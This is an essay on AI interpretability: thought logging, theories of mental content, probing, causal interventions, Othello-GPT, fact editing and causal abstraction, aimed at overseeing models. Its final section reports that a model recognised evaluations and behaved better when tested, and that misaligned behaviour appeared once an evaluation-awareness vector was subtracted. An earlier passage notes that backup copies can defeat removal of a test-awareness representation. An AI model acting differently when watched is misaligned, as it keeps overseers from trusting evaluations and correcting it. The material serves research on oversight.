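A thought-logging system would put this project into practice. It would take the computational facts about an AI system, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and return a running list of its attitudes. Chalmers's simplest example has four entries from a chess-playing system: the goal of winning the game, the judgement that moving the queen to f8 will win (with a credence, or subjective probability, of 0.8), the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log of events would contain only the move, but someone with the right theory could derive the other three entries from a log of activations.

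No log could list everything a system believes. Someone who believes that Paris is in France is arguably also disposed to believe that either Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, ranking attitudes by importance, or letting people search for those that meet some criterion. A search would suit an investigator who wants to know whether a model judged that it was being tested, but it would miss any attitude that nobody thought to look for. Chalmers makes the same complaint about probes, because researchers normally have to train one for each proposition they have in mind.

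He describes two additions to the basic log. Reason logging would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial part in producing it. In the chess log, it would link the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and the judgement that the move will win. Mechanism logging would identify the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude.

Suppose a bank's system rejects an applicant while representing both her debts and her ethnic group. A basic thought log would list both beliefs, but the bank would need reason logging to learn which of them led to the rejection, and its engineers would want mechanism logging to find out what to repair. Reason logging is the most demanding of these for the interpreter, because each link is a causal claim, and the order in which attitudes appeared is not enough to establish it.

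### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A sparse autoencoder can already log active directions token by token. Chalmers regards this as a possible step towards thought logging, but a list of concepts doesn't show how they fit together. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Adding "not" to the list wouldn't help much with a longer sentence, where "not" could apply to any of several verbs.

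Developers could identify the whole proposition a model represents and still not know whether the model believes it, has it as a goal, or only supposes it. Take the proposition that members of a certain group are often denied loans. A model that believes it might warn a bank about discrimination, a model that has it as a goal might reject the group's applications, and a model that only supposes it, to work out what would follow, might do neither. The same concepts could be active in the same combination in all three.

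Some labels may not name anything the model is representing. Templeton and colleagues found a direction that is active when Claude 3 Sonnet flatters its user, and labelled it sycophancy. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept. The direction may therefore indicate how the model is behaving rather than what it is thinking about, in which case listing "sycophancy" in a log of its thoughts would be a mistake.

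Researchers have made some progress on combining concepts into propositions. Chalmers describes a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues in which one probe finds names in a text, another finds countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. The method can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, whereas a list of concepts would contain only "Greg" and "Italy". It relies on an earlier finding that when a model binds two vectors together, they share their values in a subspace, a limited set of directions within the activation. But it works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers prepared it for.

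Attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, are harder still to identify from activations. Researchers can train a probe for belief-like states on statements known to be true or false, but they have no comparable examples labelled with a model's actual goals. Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that turns an activation into text, can express a whole proposition and an attitude toward it, though the text may be wrong.

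### Information, use and error

Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Most theories appeal to what causes the state, what the state causes, or both. Chalmers calls these information and use. Under the information principle, a neuron in the visual system represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when such edges are present, and did so in the environment where the animal evolved. Under the use principle, a state represents cats if strengthening it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Probes measure information, while patching and steering measure use.

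Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information as mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state $R$ and a feature of the world $z$, it is

$$I(R; z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over a variable's possible values. If the state and the feature are unrelated, the result is zero.

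Information in this sense is too common to determine content by itself. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. People use the information about streets to find their way but don't use the information about ink, so the map represents only the streets. Language models raise the same difficulty. If the texts about spiders in a test set are exactly the ones that mention webs, an activation that picks them out perfectly carries as much information about webs as about spiders.

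Some representations may carry no information about the present state of the world. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of concepts of representation across several fields, gives the example of imagined trajectories, which help a system learn for tasks it may face in future. A model's plan is similar, because it represents something that may never happen. Chalmers adds that explaining meaning by information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Explaining it by use works better for those concepts but often leaves several interpretations open.

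The two principles can also assign different contents to the same state. The Golden Gate Bridge direction is weakly active on other landmarks, which suggests a broad content, while the effect of steering suggests the bridge alone. If the narrower content is right, the activity on other landmarks is a kind of mistake.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes room for mistakes of this kind. Her account starts from a task $D$, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. For each input $s$, the model computes an activation vector $h(s)$, and all of these together form a pattern:

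$$h(D) = \{\, h(s) \mid s \in D \,\}$$

Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations $h(s)$ to represent a property: the pattern should carry information about the property, the system should use that information to perform the task, and it should be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property on some input. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

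Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent a noun as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents the input if it leads the rest of the network to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. If an activation represented whatever triggers it, this one would represent something like "verbs, and also 'waltzes' in this sentence", and it could never be wrong.

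One way to allow for error is to fix a state's content at an earlier time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, attribute to the philosopher Fred Dretske the view that a state's content depends on the information it carried at the end of the learning period. An activation that occurred with verbs at the end of learning would still represent a verb if the noun "waltzes" later triggered it.

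Some philosophers don't include the possibility of error among their criteria for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. Yetman also leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass directions reversed will reliably get lost, but because of how they read the map, not because of an error in it. Chalmers regards the possibility of error as a condition that a good theory of content has to meet, not as something that helps determine the content of a particular state. That seems right, but error is still just as important to overseers, who especially need to know when a model has got something wrong.

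Whether a state is in error can depend on the task. *Use and usability* discusses an electrical outlet that triggers a representation of a face, which is a mistake if the task is to identify other humans. With language models, it is often unclear which task to use because, as Harding notes, developers train them in stages with different objectives. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, much of which is false. Suppose researchers find a direction that is active on true statements and also on a popular myth. The model may be misrepresenting the myth as true or correctly representing it as something people write.

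### Content that depends on the world outside

On externalist theories, a state's content depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. The standard example, which Chalmers retells, is Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet whose oceans are filled with XYZ, a substance that looks and behaves like water but isn't H₂O. The word "water" refers to H₂O when I use it and to XYZ when my twin there uses it, although nothing in our heads accounts for the difference. If the same holds for AI systems, two models could have identical activations but represent different things, and recording the activations would not reveal the difference.

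Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a more ordinary example. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch it turn her data, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, into the score. She points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it doesn't mean anything by itself, and Lucie still doesn't know what her score means after seeing the entire computation.

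The network's history is more relevant to her question. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human credit assessors had given. With other training data, the same program might have estimated people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of content for AI systems should be externalist. They start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of its causal history. They also think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings and need adapting.

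The story shows less about the neuron in the middle, because Lucie's bank has no interpretability tools. A researcher with a probe might discover that the neuron responds to late payments. But to train the probe, the researcher would need to know which customers had paid late, which is a fact about the world outside the network. So current methods already rely on more than a record of the network's internals.

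Chalmers's first reply to externalism makes this reliance explicit by adding environmental facts to the interpreter's data. Lewis had already put Karl's physical history into P. Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to specify the relevant facts, and that some may be unknown. A developer has the training texts, but the word "water" in those texts is connected with water through the lives of their writers, which no company has on record. This hardly matters for familiar words, because we already know what English speakers mean by "water", but it matters more for a direction that doesn't correspond to any English word.

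Externalism also doesn't stop developers from tracking a state from one run to the next. The scale on a thermometer depends on facts outside it, but anyone who has the scale can read the temperature from the column alone. A model's training history doesn't change between runs, so if that history gives a direction its content, a label that was right in one run is still right in the next. The exceptions are contents that depend on the current situation, such as which person the model represents as its user.

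Another reply is to settle for narrow content, the part of content that depends only on the system's internal states. Lewis defends something similar in his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, using an example from Saul Kripke. Pierre has heard of a city called Londres and believes that it is pretty. Londres is London, so we say that he believes London is pretty. If the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, even if he had been psychologically just the same. Lewis wanted an interpretation to capture what the two cases have in common, because that governs Pierre's behaviour, such as asking for a ticket to Londres.

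Narrow content may therefore be enough to predict what a model will do next, but an overseer often needs to know what the action will affect. If a model has the goal of deleting "the folder that the user mentioned", the overseer needs to know which folder that is. As a compromise, Chalmers proposes using environmental facts where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they are not. This should work well for the folder if someone has kept a text log of the conversation.

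Developers can't simply read off narrow content either. Lewis thinks that it depends on the causal roles that internal states normally play in systems of the same kind. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, which stores the number 6099241494 in one of its registers by being in a certain hardware state. In a defective unit, this state might not have its usual effects. Lewis says that the unit still stores the number, because the state normally plays that role in the 58C.

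Copies of a language model with the same weights clearly belong to one kind, but it is less clear whether a fine-tuned version does too. If fine-tuning changes what a direction does, the direction may have kept its old content and become defective, or it may have acquired new content. Lewis accepts that the choice of kind is sometimes unclear, and that attitudes are then partly indeterminate. Developers who apply labels from an old version to a new one should check that the directions still have the same causes and effects.

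### Whether there are beliefs to log

Some people will object that thought logging has nothing to record because AI systems don't have beliefs or desires, perhaps because they think these require consciousness, understanding or a mind, which AI systems lack. Chalmers responds by using generalised propositional attitudes, which we can define so that they don't require a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Generalised attitudes also include map-like representations that don't have the structure of a sentence, such as a mouse's sense of where places are.

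Goldstein and Levinstein address the objection more directly by testing language models against existing theories. They look for internal states that carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, which for a language model is its training. They argue that language models meet all five conditions. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive, although the models' behaviour in games is suggestive.

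Generalised attitudes avoid the argument about minds, but they make a log less informative. If a thermostat has goals, an entry that lists a goal could mean very little. A thermostat won't look for another way to heat the room if someone disconnects the boiler, and overseers worry about AI systems that would look for another way to reach a goal. So a useful entry would have to include how persistently the model pursues the goal and in what range of situations. Chalmers keeps one requirement from ordinary psychology, that a system with a desire tends to do what it believes will satisfy it. A model without that tendency wouldn't have the goal, even if the log listed it.

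Beliefs need some stability too. Chalmers says that if a model consistently gives the same answer to a question, this suggests a belief, whether true or false. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, the model may be making different judgements at different times without a settled belief. Eric Schwitzgebel calls the human equivalent "in-between believing". A log could still record each judgement accurately, but it would be wrong to summarise them by saying that the model believes one answer or the other.

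Chalmers also considers the objection that there is no need to attribute attitudes to a system, since its algorithm already explains everything it does. He agrees that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better. But he argues that people may be unable to follow it, that it won't give the system's reasons, and that it may leave out patterns that hold across many different computations. He is less committed to belief and desire in particular, and thinks researchers may replace them with more precise categories as they learn how AI systems work.

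## The view that interventions show what a state represents

A researcher can test whether an activation represents a spider by changing it and seeing what the model does next. On the interventionist view, a state represents something for a system if changing the state changes the system's behaviour in the way a change in that thing should. The swap of "spider" for "ant" tested this, and it changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

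Interventionism began as a theory of causation, developed in most detail by the philosopher James Woodward. On this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else in the system stayed fixed. The relation runs one way, so turning a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring rain. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply this idea to neural networks. They argue that we can't settle what a language model represents by describing it as a predictor of tokens or a series of matrix multiplications. Such a description may be accurate, but it leaves out which internal states affect which outputs.

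Almost any damage to a network changes its behaviour, so a change alone proves little about what a state represents. Millière and Buckner therefore look for a change that fits the hypothesis about the state and that damage would not explain. If the altered model had answered "purple", the researchers would have learned only that their intervention had disrupted it.

### Why a probe is not enough

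Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that wouldn't mean the pond represented the word. Similarly, a probe may recover a property from activations that do not represent it.

Part of the trouble is that a powerful probe can do the work itself. The comparison with a probe trained on random labels, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 as a control task, gives a measure of this:

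$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a simple probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and learns random labels with 60 per cent accuracy, while a larger probe scores 96 and 90. The simple probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 35 points, and the larger probe's is only 6. Because the larger probe can learn almost any labelling, its success is weaker evidence about the activations. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations. They also describe a method by Voita and Titov that scores a probe on both accuracy and complexity, which shows how easily the property can be extracted as well as whether it can be.

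Even a perfectly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. An activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. Amnesic probing tests for this by removing what the probe found. If $w$ is the direction along which a probe separates, say, positive from negative sentiment, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

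This intervention sets the component of the activation $h$ along the direction $w$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers usually repeat the step until no simple probe can detect the property. If the model then does worse at a task, it probably used the information, unless the procedure also removed something else.

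Pushing the activation towards a particular wrong value is a more informative test than deleting the information. Ravfogel and colleagues did this in 2021 with the language model BERT, using sentences in which a relative clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "the keys that the man lost are here". To choose "are" over "is", a reader has to know that "the man" belongs to the clause and "are" does not. They used probes to find the directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. If BERT uses this distinction as English grammar requires, it should make more agreement errors when its representation of the main verb is moved towards "inside", and fewer when it is moved towards "outside". The results fitted this prediction. Random damage to the representation could explain the increase in errors but is unlikely to explain the decrease.

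### A board game inside a network

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips the colour of any straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc is placed, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

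In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. The version that later researchers mostly studied was trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good. It became very accurate at this, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

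The researchers then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the network's activations, and they did so reliably. But these probes were nonlinear and powerful enough to raise the doubt above, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the possibility that the probe computed the board when the network had not.

The researchers next intervened on the network's activations. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum post about the paper, describes the method. The researchers took a board position and chose a slightly different one, for instance with one disc flipped. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations, but not the weights, until the probes' output matched the altered position. When the network finished its computation, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although the moves in its input still led to the original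 one.

*Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that some of the altered boards were positions that no ordinary game could reach. This helps rule out the possibility that the network stored only a summary of the moves, from which the probe worked out the board. An edit to such a summary might succeed by making it resemble the summary of another game, but no other game leads to an unreachable board. The network seems instead to have combined the states of individual squares, as someone who knew the rules would.

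A follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), changed the account of what those states represent. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues instead used "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move, and found that linear probes were enough. Under these labels, a black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. If the network represents ownership along a fixed direction, black discs switch sides along it when the turn changes, so a linear probe for colour fails. The new labels also suit the task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

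The linear directions made editing easier too. Nanda and colleagues could add a vector to make an empty square count as the current player's, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. The original probes had recovered the right information, but in terms the network didn't use. An overseer could make the same mistake by using a label that is accurate enough for prediction but doesn't match the model's own categories.

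Othello also provides an example of a network containing information it does not use. Hazineh and colleagues trained Othello models of different depths and, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. But Millière and Buckner report that the representation affected the choice of moves only in the deeper models, from the middle layers onwards. A researcher relying on probes alone would have concluded that both the shallow and the deeper models used their representations of the board.

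Later studies tested more models and varied the rules. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on the game and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules so that the same list of moves can lead to different boards, which lets researchers separate a representation of the board from a representation of the moves.

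It is less clear how far these results apply to ordinary language models. Othello has a small, exact state that fully determines the right answers, so researchers knew what to look for and what an edit should do. Nobody has a comparable specification of the state of a conversation. Millière and Buckner also point out that networks often rely on shallow regularities until these stop improving their predictions, and that a model of the real world would be far harder to learn than a model of a board.

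In 2021, another group led by a researcher named Li ran an experiment somewhat closer to ordinary language, using texts that describe pouring coloured liquids in and out of beakers. They inserted activations from a text in which one beaker had been emptied into the model's activations for a text in which a different beaker had been emptied. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but the model's continuations became more consistent with that situation. They were not always consistent with it, so the model's representation was at best approximate. The same procedure failed on a similar network with random weights, which suggests that the procedure alone hadn't produced the effect.

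### Tracing and editing facts

Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to study how a language model recalls facts about the real world in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one of the original activations at a time. If restoring an activation made "Seattle" likely again, that activation had carried something the model needed to produce the answer.

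This method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. This fits an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also describe, that MLPs work like memories in which a key retrieves a value. Here the key would be a pattern representing the Space Needle, and the value would be information about it, including its location.

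Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the weights of a single MLP matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + u\,v^\top$$

The vector $v$ makes the change apply mainly to the chosen subject, and $u$ supplies the new information. After such an edit, a model's output could put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in sentences worded differently from the one used to make the edit. The researchers seemed to have found where the model stored a fact and replaced it.

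Later work weakened that reading. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues compared the results of tracing and editing. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. They found almost no relation between tracing effects and editing success. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing result for that fact.

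*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about related facts. For example, an edit that gives someone a new son should also change the model's answers about who that son's siblings are. The editing methods tested often changed the target sentence without consistently changing what follows from it.

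These findings show that getting the intended answer is not enough to establish that an edit changed what the model represents. A change to the model's representation of where the Eiffel Tower is should also affect its answers about nearby restaurants and the local language, but not its answers about the Louvre. Tracing may still have correctly identified which activations affected the answer, because an edit there can produce "Rome" by overriding the old information further along the path to the output.

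### An exact standard

The theory of causal abstraction fully specifies what should happen after an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm it supposedly carries out as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with another, in the simplest case a fixed value, and recomputing every variable that depends on it.

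Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler algorithm. A function $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm matches the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

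We get the left side by intervening on the network, running it and translating the result. We get the right side by making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. In the simplest case, a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of activations in the network, and the groups don't overlap. The translation may ignore activations that belong to no group.

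Geiger and colleagues build a tiny network by hand to show how a group of activations can carry one variable. Part of the network computes whether two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are the same. One unit computes $x_1 - x_2$ and another computes $x_2 - x_1$, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The two outputs are equal only when the numbers are the same. The pair of units carries this variable, because either unit alone can also output zero when the numbers differ. The first, for example, outputs zero whenever $x_2$ is larger.

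### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It always gives the right total, but it could calculate it in several ways. One hypothesis is that it first computes a hidden variable $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. We think we have found the activations that carry $S$ and want to test this.

The test, an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, such as (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source. The researcher runs the network on the source and saves the activations that supposedly carry $S$, which should be $4 + 5 = 9$. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replacing the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds the base's $c$ to the source's $S$ and outputs $9 + 3 = 12$. If the activations actually carry $b + c$, their saved value is $5 + 9 = 14$, and the network outputs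 $1 + 14 = 15$.

An answer of 12 would rule out $b + c$ without establishing $a + b$, because if the activations carried only $c$, the network would compute $1 + 2 + 9$, which is also 12. Changing one number in the source removes the coincidence.

| What the patched activations carry | Answer with source (4, 5, 9) | Answer with source (6, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 11 |
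| $b$ | 9 | 9 |
| $c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $b + c$ | 15 | 15 |
| $a + c$ | 15 | 17 |
| $a + b + c$ | 18 | 20 |

Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs and count how often the network agrees with the algorithm. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$ (here $b$ is a whole input and not the second number), the interchange-intervention accuracy is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

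The subscript $S \leftarrow s$ means that $S$, or the activations that supposedly carry it, is set to the value it had on the source. The bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A network that matched the algorithm on 850,000 of those pairs would score 0.85.

A wrong hypothesis can still pass some tests. Over all million pairs, activations that carried only $c$ would give the answer predicted by $a + b$ about 5.5 per cent of the time, and activations that carried $b + c$ would do so 6.7 per cent of the time. The pass rate can be much higher if the pairs are poorly chosen. If every source had the same $c$ as its base, activations that carried the complete total would pass every test for $a + b$. A high score therefore supports a hypothesis only if the set includes many pairs on which plausible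 rival hypotheses predict different answers.

### Searching for the variable

So far the example has assumed that we know which activations to patch. Finding them is usually the hardest part in a trained network, because a variable rarely has its own dedicated neurons. Suppose a network stores $S$ and another quantity $T$ in two neurons, one holding $S + T$ and the other $S - T$. On the base input, with $S = 3$ and $T = 1$, the neurons hold (4, 2). On the source input, with $S = 9$ and $T = 5$, they hold (14, 4). Patching the first neuron gives (14, 2), which encodes $S = 8$ and $T = 6$, values that neither input produced. To transfer $S$ alone, we have to patch along the diagonal, the direction in which both neurons change equally. This gives (10, 8), which encodes $S = 9$ and $T = 1$.

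Distributed alignment search looks for such diagonals automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number $k$ of directions. A matrix $R$ holds these directions as columns, all of length one and at right angles to one another. The program patches only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R R^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

At first the directions are arbitrary, and the network's answers after the patch fit the hypothesis badly. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the network, to bring the answers closer to those the algorithm gives under the same swap. The researcher measures accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

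Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Psychologists, who also give this task to children and chimpanzees, had proposed an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers found no groups of neurons in the network that corresponded to those steps. They found the algorithm only when they allowed the search to rotate the space of activations.

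In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the method to the addition problem. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, and searched each layer for 256 directions that carried a given variable. Up to layer 4, they could find $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, they found $a + b$ more accurately than $b + c$ or $a + c$, probably because the model reads from left to right and can combine $a$ with $b$ before it reaches $c$. But they found none of these partial sums with full accuracy, so the model doesn't simply add two numbers and then the third.

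The hypothesis that the patched directions carry the complete total was perfectly accurate at every layer, but that accuracy is no evidence of how the model adds. If a patch transfers everything in the source that matters to the answer, the network gives the source's answer, whatever steps it takes to get there. A hypothesis that doesn't specify intermediate steps can therefore easily be accurate.

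Pîslar and colleagues note that a score such as 70 per cent could mean that the algorithm is mostly right, or that it is a thoroughly misleading account that happens to predict many answers. They propose letting different algorithms cover different inputs, and reporting how many inputs have an account with real intermediate steps at a given level of accuracy. On a second task, with 64 problems in simple logic, single algorithms accounted for at most about half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while some combinations of two accounted for 75 or 88 per cent. This method is more informative than an average because it shows which inputs the explanation covers. But a combination fitted closely enough to past results could become a list of exceptions.

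Distributed alignment search shares some of a probe's weaknesses. It uses the hypothesis to guide the search, and a powerful search may find directions that work only on the kinds of input it has seen. Its advantage over a probe is that it scores directions by what the rest of the network does with them, so information that no later layer uses can't score highly. Geiger and colleagues think the best check is whether the result predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found this way helped to predict how models would handle variants of a task. In one task, models judged whether a price fell between two others, and the variants changed the currency.

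Restricting the search to straight directions also matters, because a search that can use any mapping can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

### Room for error

Causal abstraction can explain how a state might misrepresent something, but the explanation has a drawback. Suppose the adding network answers 14 for (7, 6, 2), and patching shows that the activations for $S$ have the effect they normally have when $a + b$ is 12. We would naturally say that the network got the total wrong because it misrepresented the sum of 7 and 6.

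But the difficulty in Harding's "waltzes" example also arises here. An algorithm whose variable equals $a + b$, except that 7 and 6 make 12, fits the network perfectly. If the state represents that variable, it made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues accept that we can attribute an error to the state only if we prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits better. They suggest that the simpler one may predict new cases better, or that the larger system may treat the odd answer as something to correct. Both are sensible reasons for the preference, but neither is a further fact about what happened when someone patched the network. Testing whether the network behaves "as a change in X should" therefore already relies on a judgement about which X is worth attributing.

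### Networks that compensate

Another objection is that networks can compensate for damage. Researchers in the 1980s noticed that neural networks tend to get worse gradually as they lose parts. In language models the compensation can be more specific. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that a later layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. The model had not been trained with dropout, which switches off parts at random and would have trained it to work without them.

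When a later component compensates for one that has been removed, the removed component seems to matter less than it did. Suppose one component adds 5 points to the score of the right answer and a later one adds 1. When a researcher removes the first, the second raises its contribution to 4. The score falls from 6 to 4, so the first component appears to contribute only 2 points.

Woodward's definition provides part of the answer, because it requires everything else to stay fixed. Researchers can meet that condition in a neural network by holding the later component at its value from the original run. The score then falls from 6 to 1, and this 5-point drop measures what the earlier component contributed in that run. The smaller drop is also correct, but it measures how much the model would lose without the component.

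Replacing a value is also less likely to cause this problem than removing it. An interchange intervention gives the later layers an activation of a kind they normally receive, so no value is obviously missing. A second copy of the information can still interfere. If one part of the adding network carries the source's $S$ and another still carries the base's, the answer may be neither 12 nor 6. Accuracy would then fall, so the researcher could at least tell that the patch had not captured the whole vehicle.

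A similar problem arose with the Othello edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues changed the activations in several layers. Editing one layer had some effect, but editing several worked better. The paper attributes this to the network building and using its representation of the board over many layers, so a researcher may be able to read the board in one place but need to change it in several.

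Compensation therefore affects negative results much more than positive ones. If an edit changes the predicted moves to exactly those legal on the new board, possible backup pathways don't make the result less convincing. But if an overseer removes a model's representation that it is being tested and the model behaves just as before, a backup copy may be the reason.

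## The view that partial, tested readouts are enough for oversight

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found none. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

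The researchers had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little of what was happening inside the model, but they still learned that they couldn't trust the original score. DeepMind's team concludes that partial understanding can be enough. On this view, overseers need readings that predict particular failures and help prevent them, and they can test how good those readings are. Doctors similarly rely on blood tests without always knowing why a disease changes the result.

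The intervention also needs testing. Subtracting the vector might have caused misaligned behaviour by disrupting the model in some unrelated way, and DeepMind's team considers ruling this out a core difficulty. One check would be to subtract random vectors of the same length and see whether the rate of misaligned behaviour rises as much.

### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability. Its supporters pick tasks that matter for safety and use whatever method does best, including methods that don't look inside the model. Ambitious interpretability aims for a complete account of how a model computes its answers, which would let developers rule out hidden failures. Barez and colleagues judge the ambitious approach harder for a deceptive model to defeat, but much harder to apply to large models and slower to produce useful results.

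DeepMind's team used to pursue the ambitious goal and put much of its effort in 2024 into sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an autoencoder's dictionary against, so the team looked for a practical task where a good dictionary should help. It chose detecting from activations whether a user wanted something harmful, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025.

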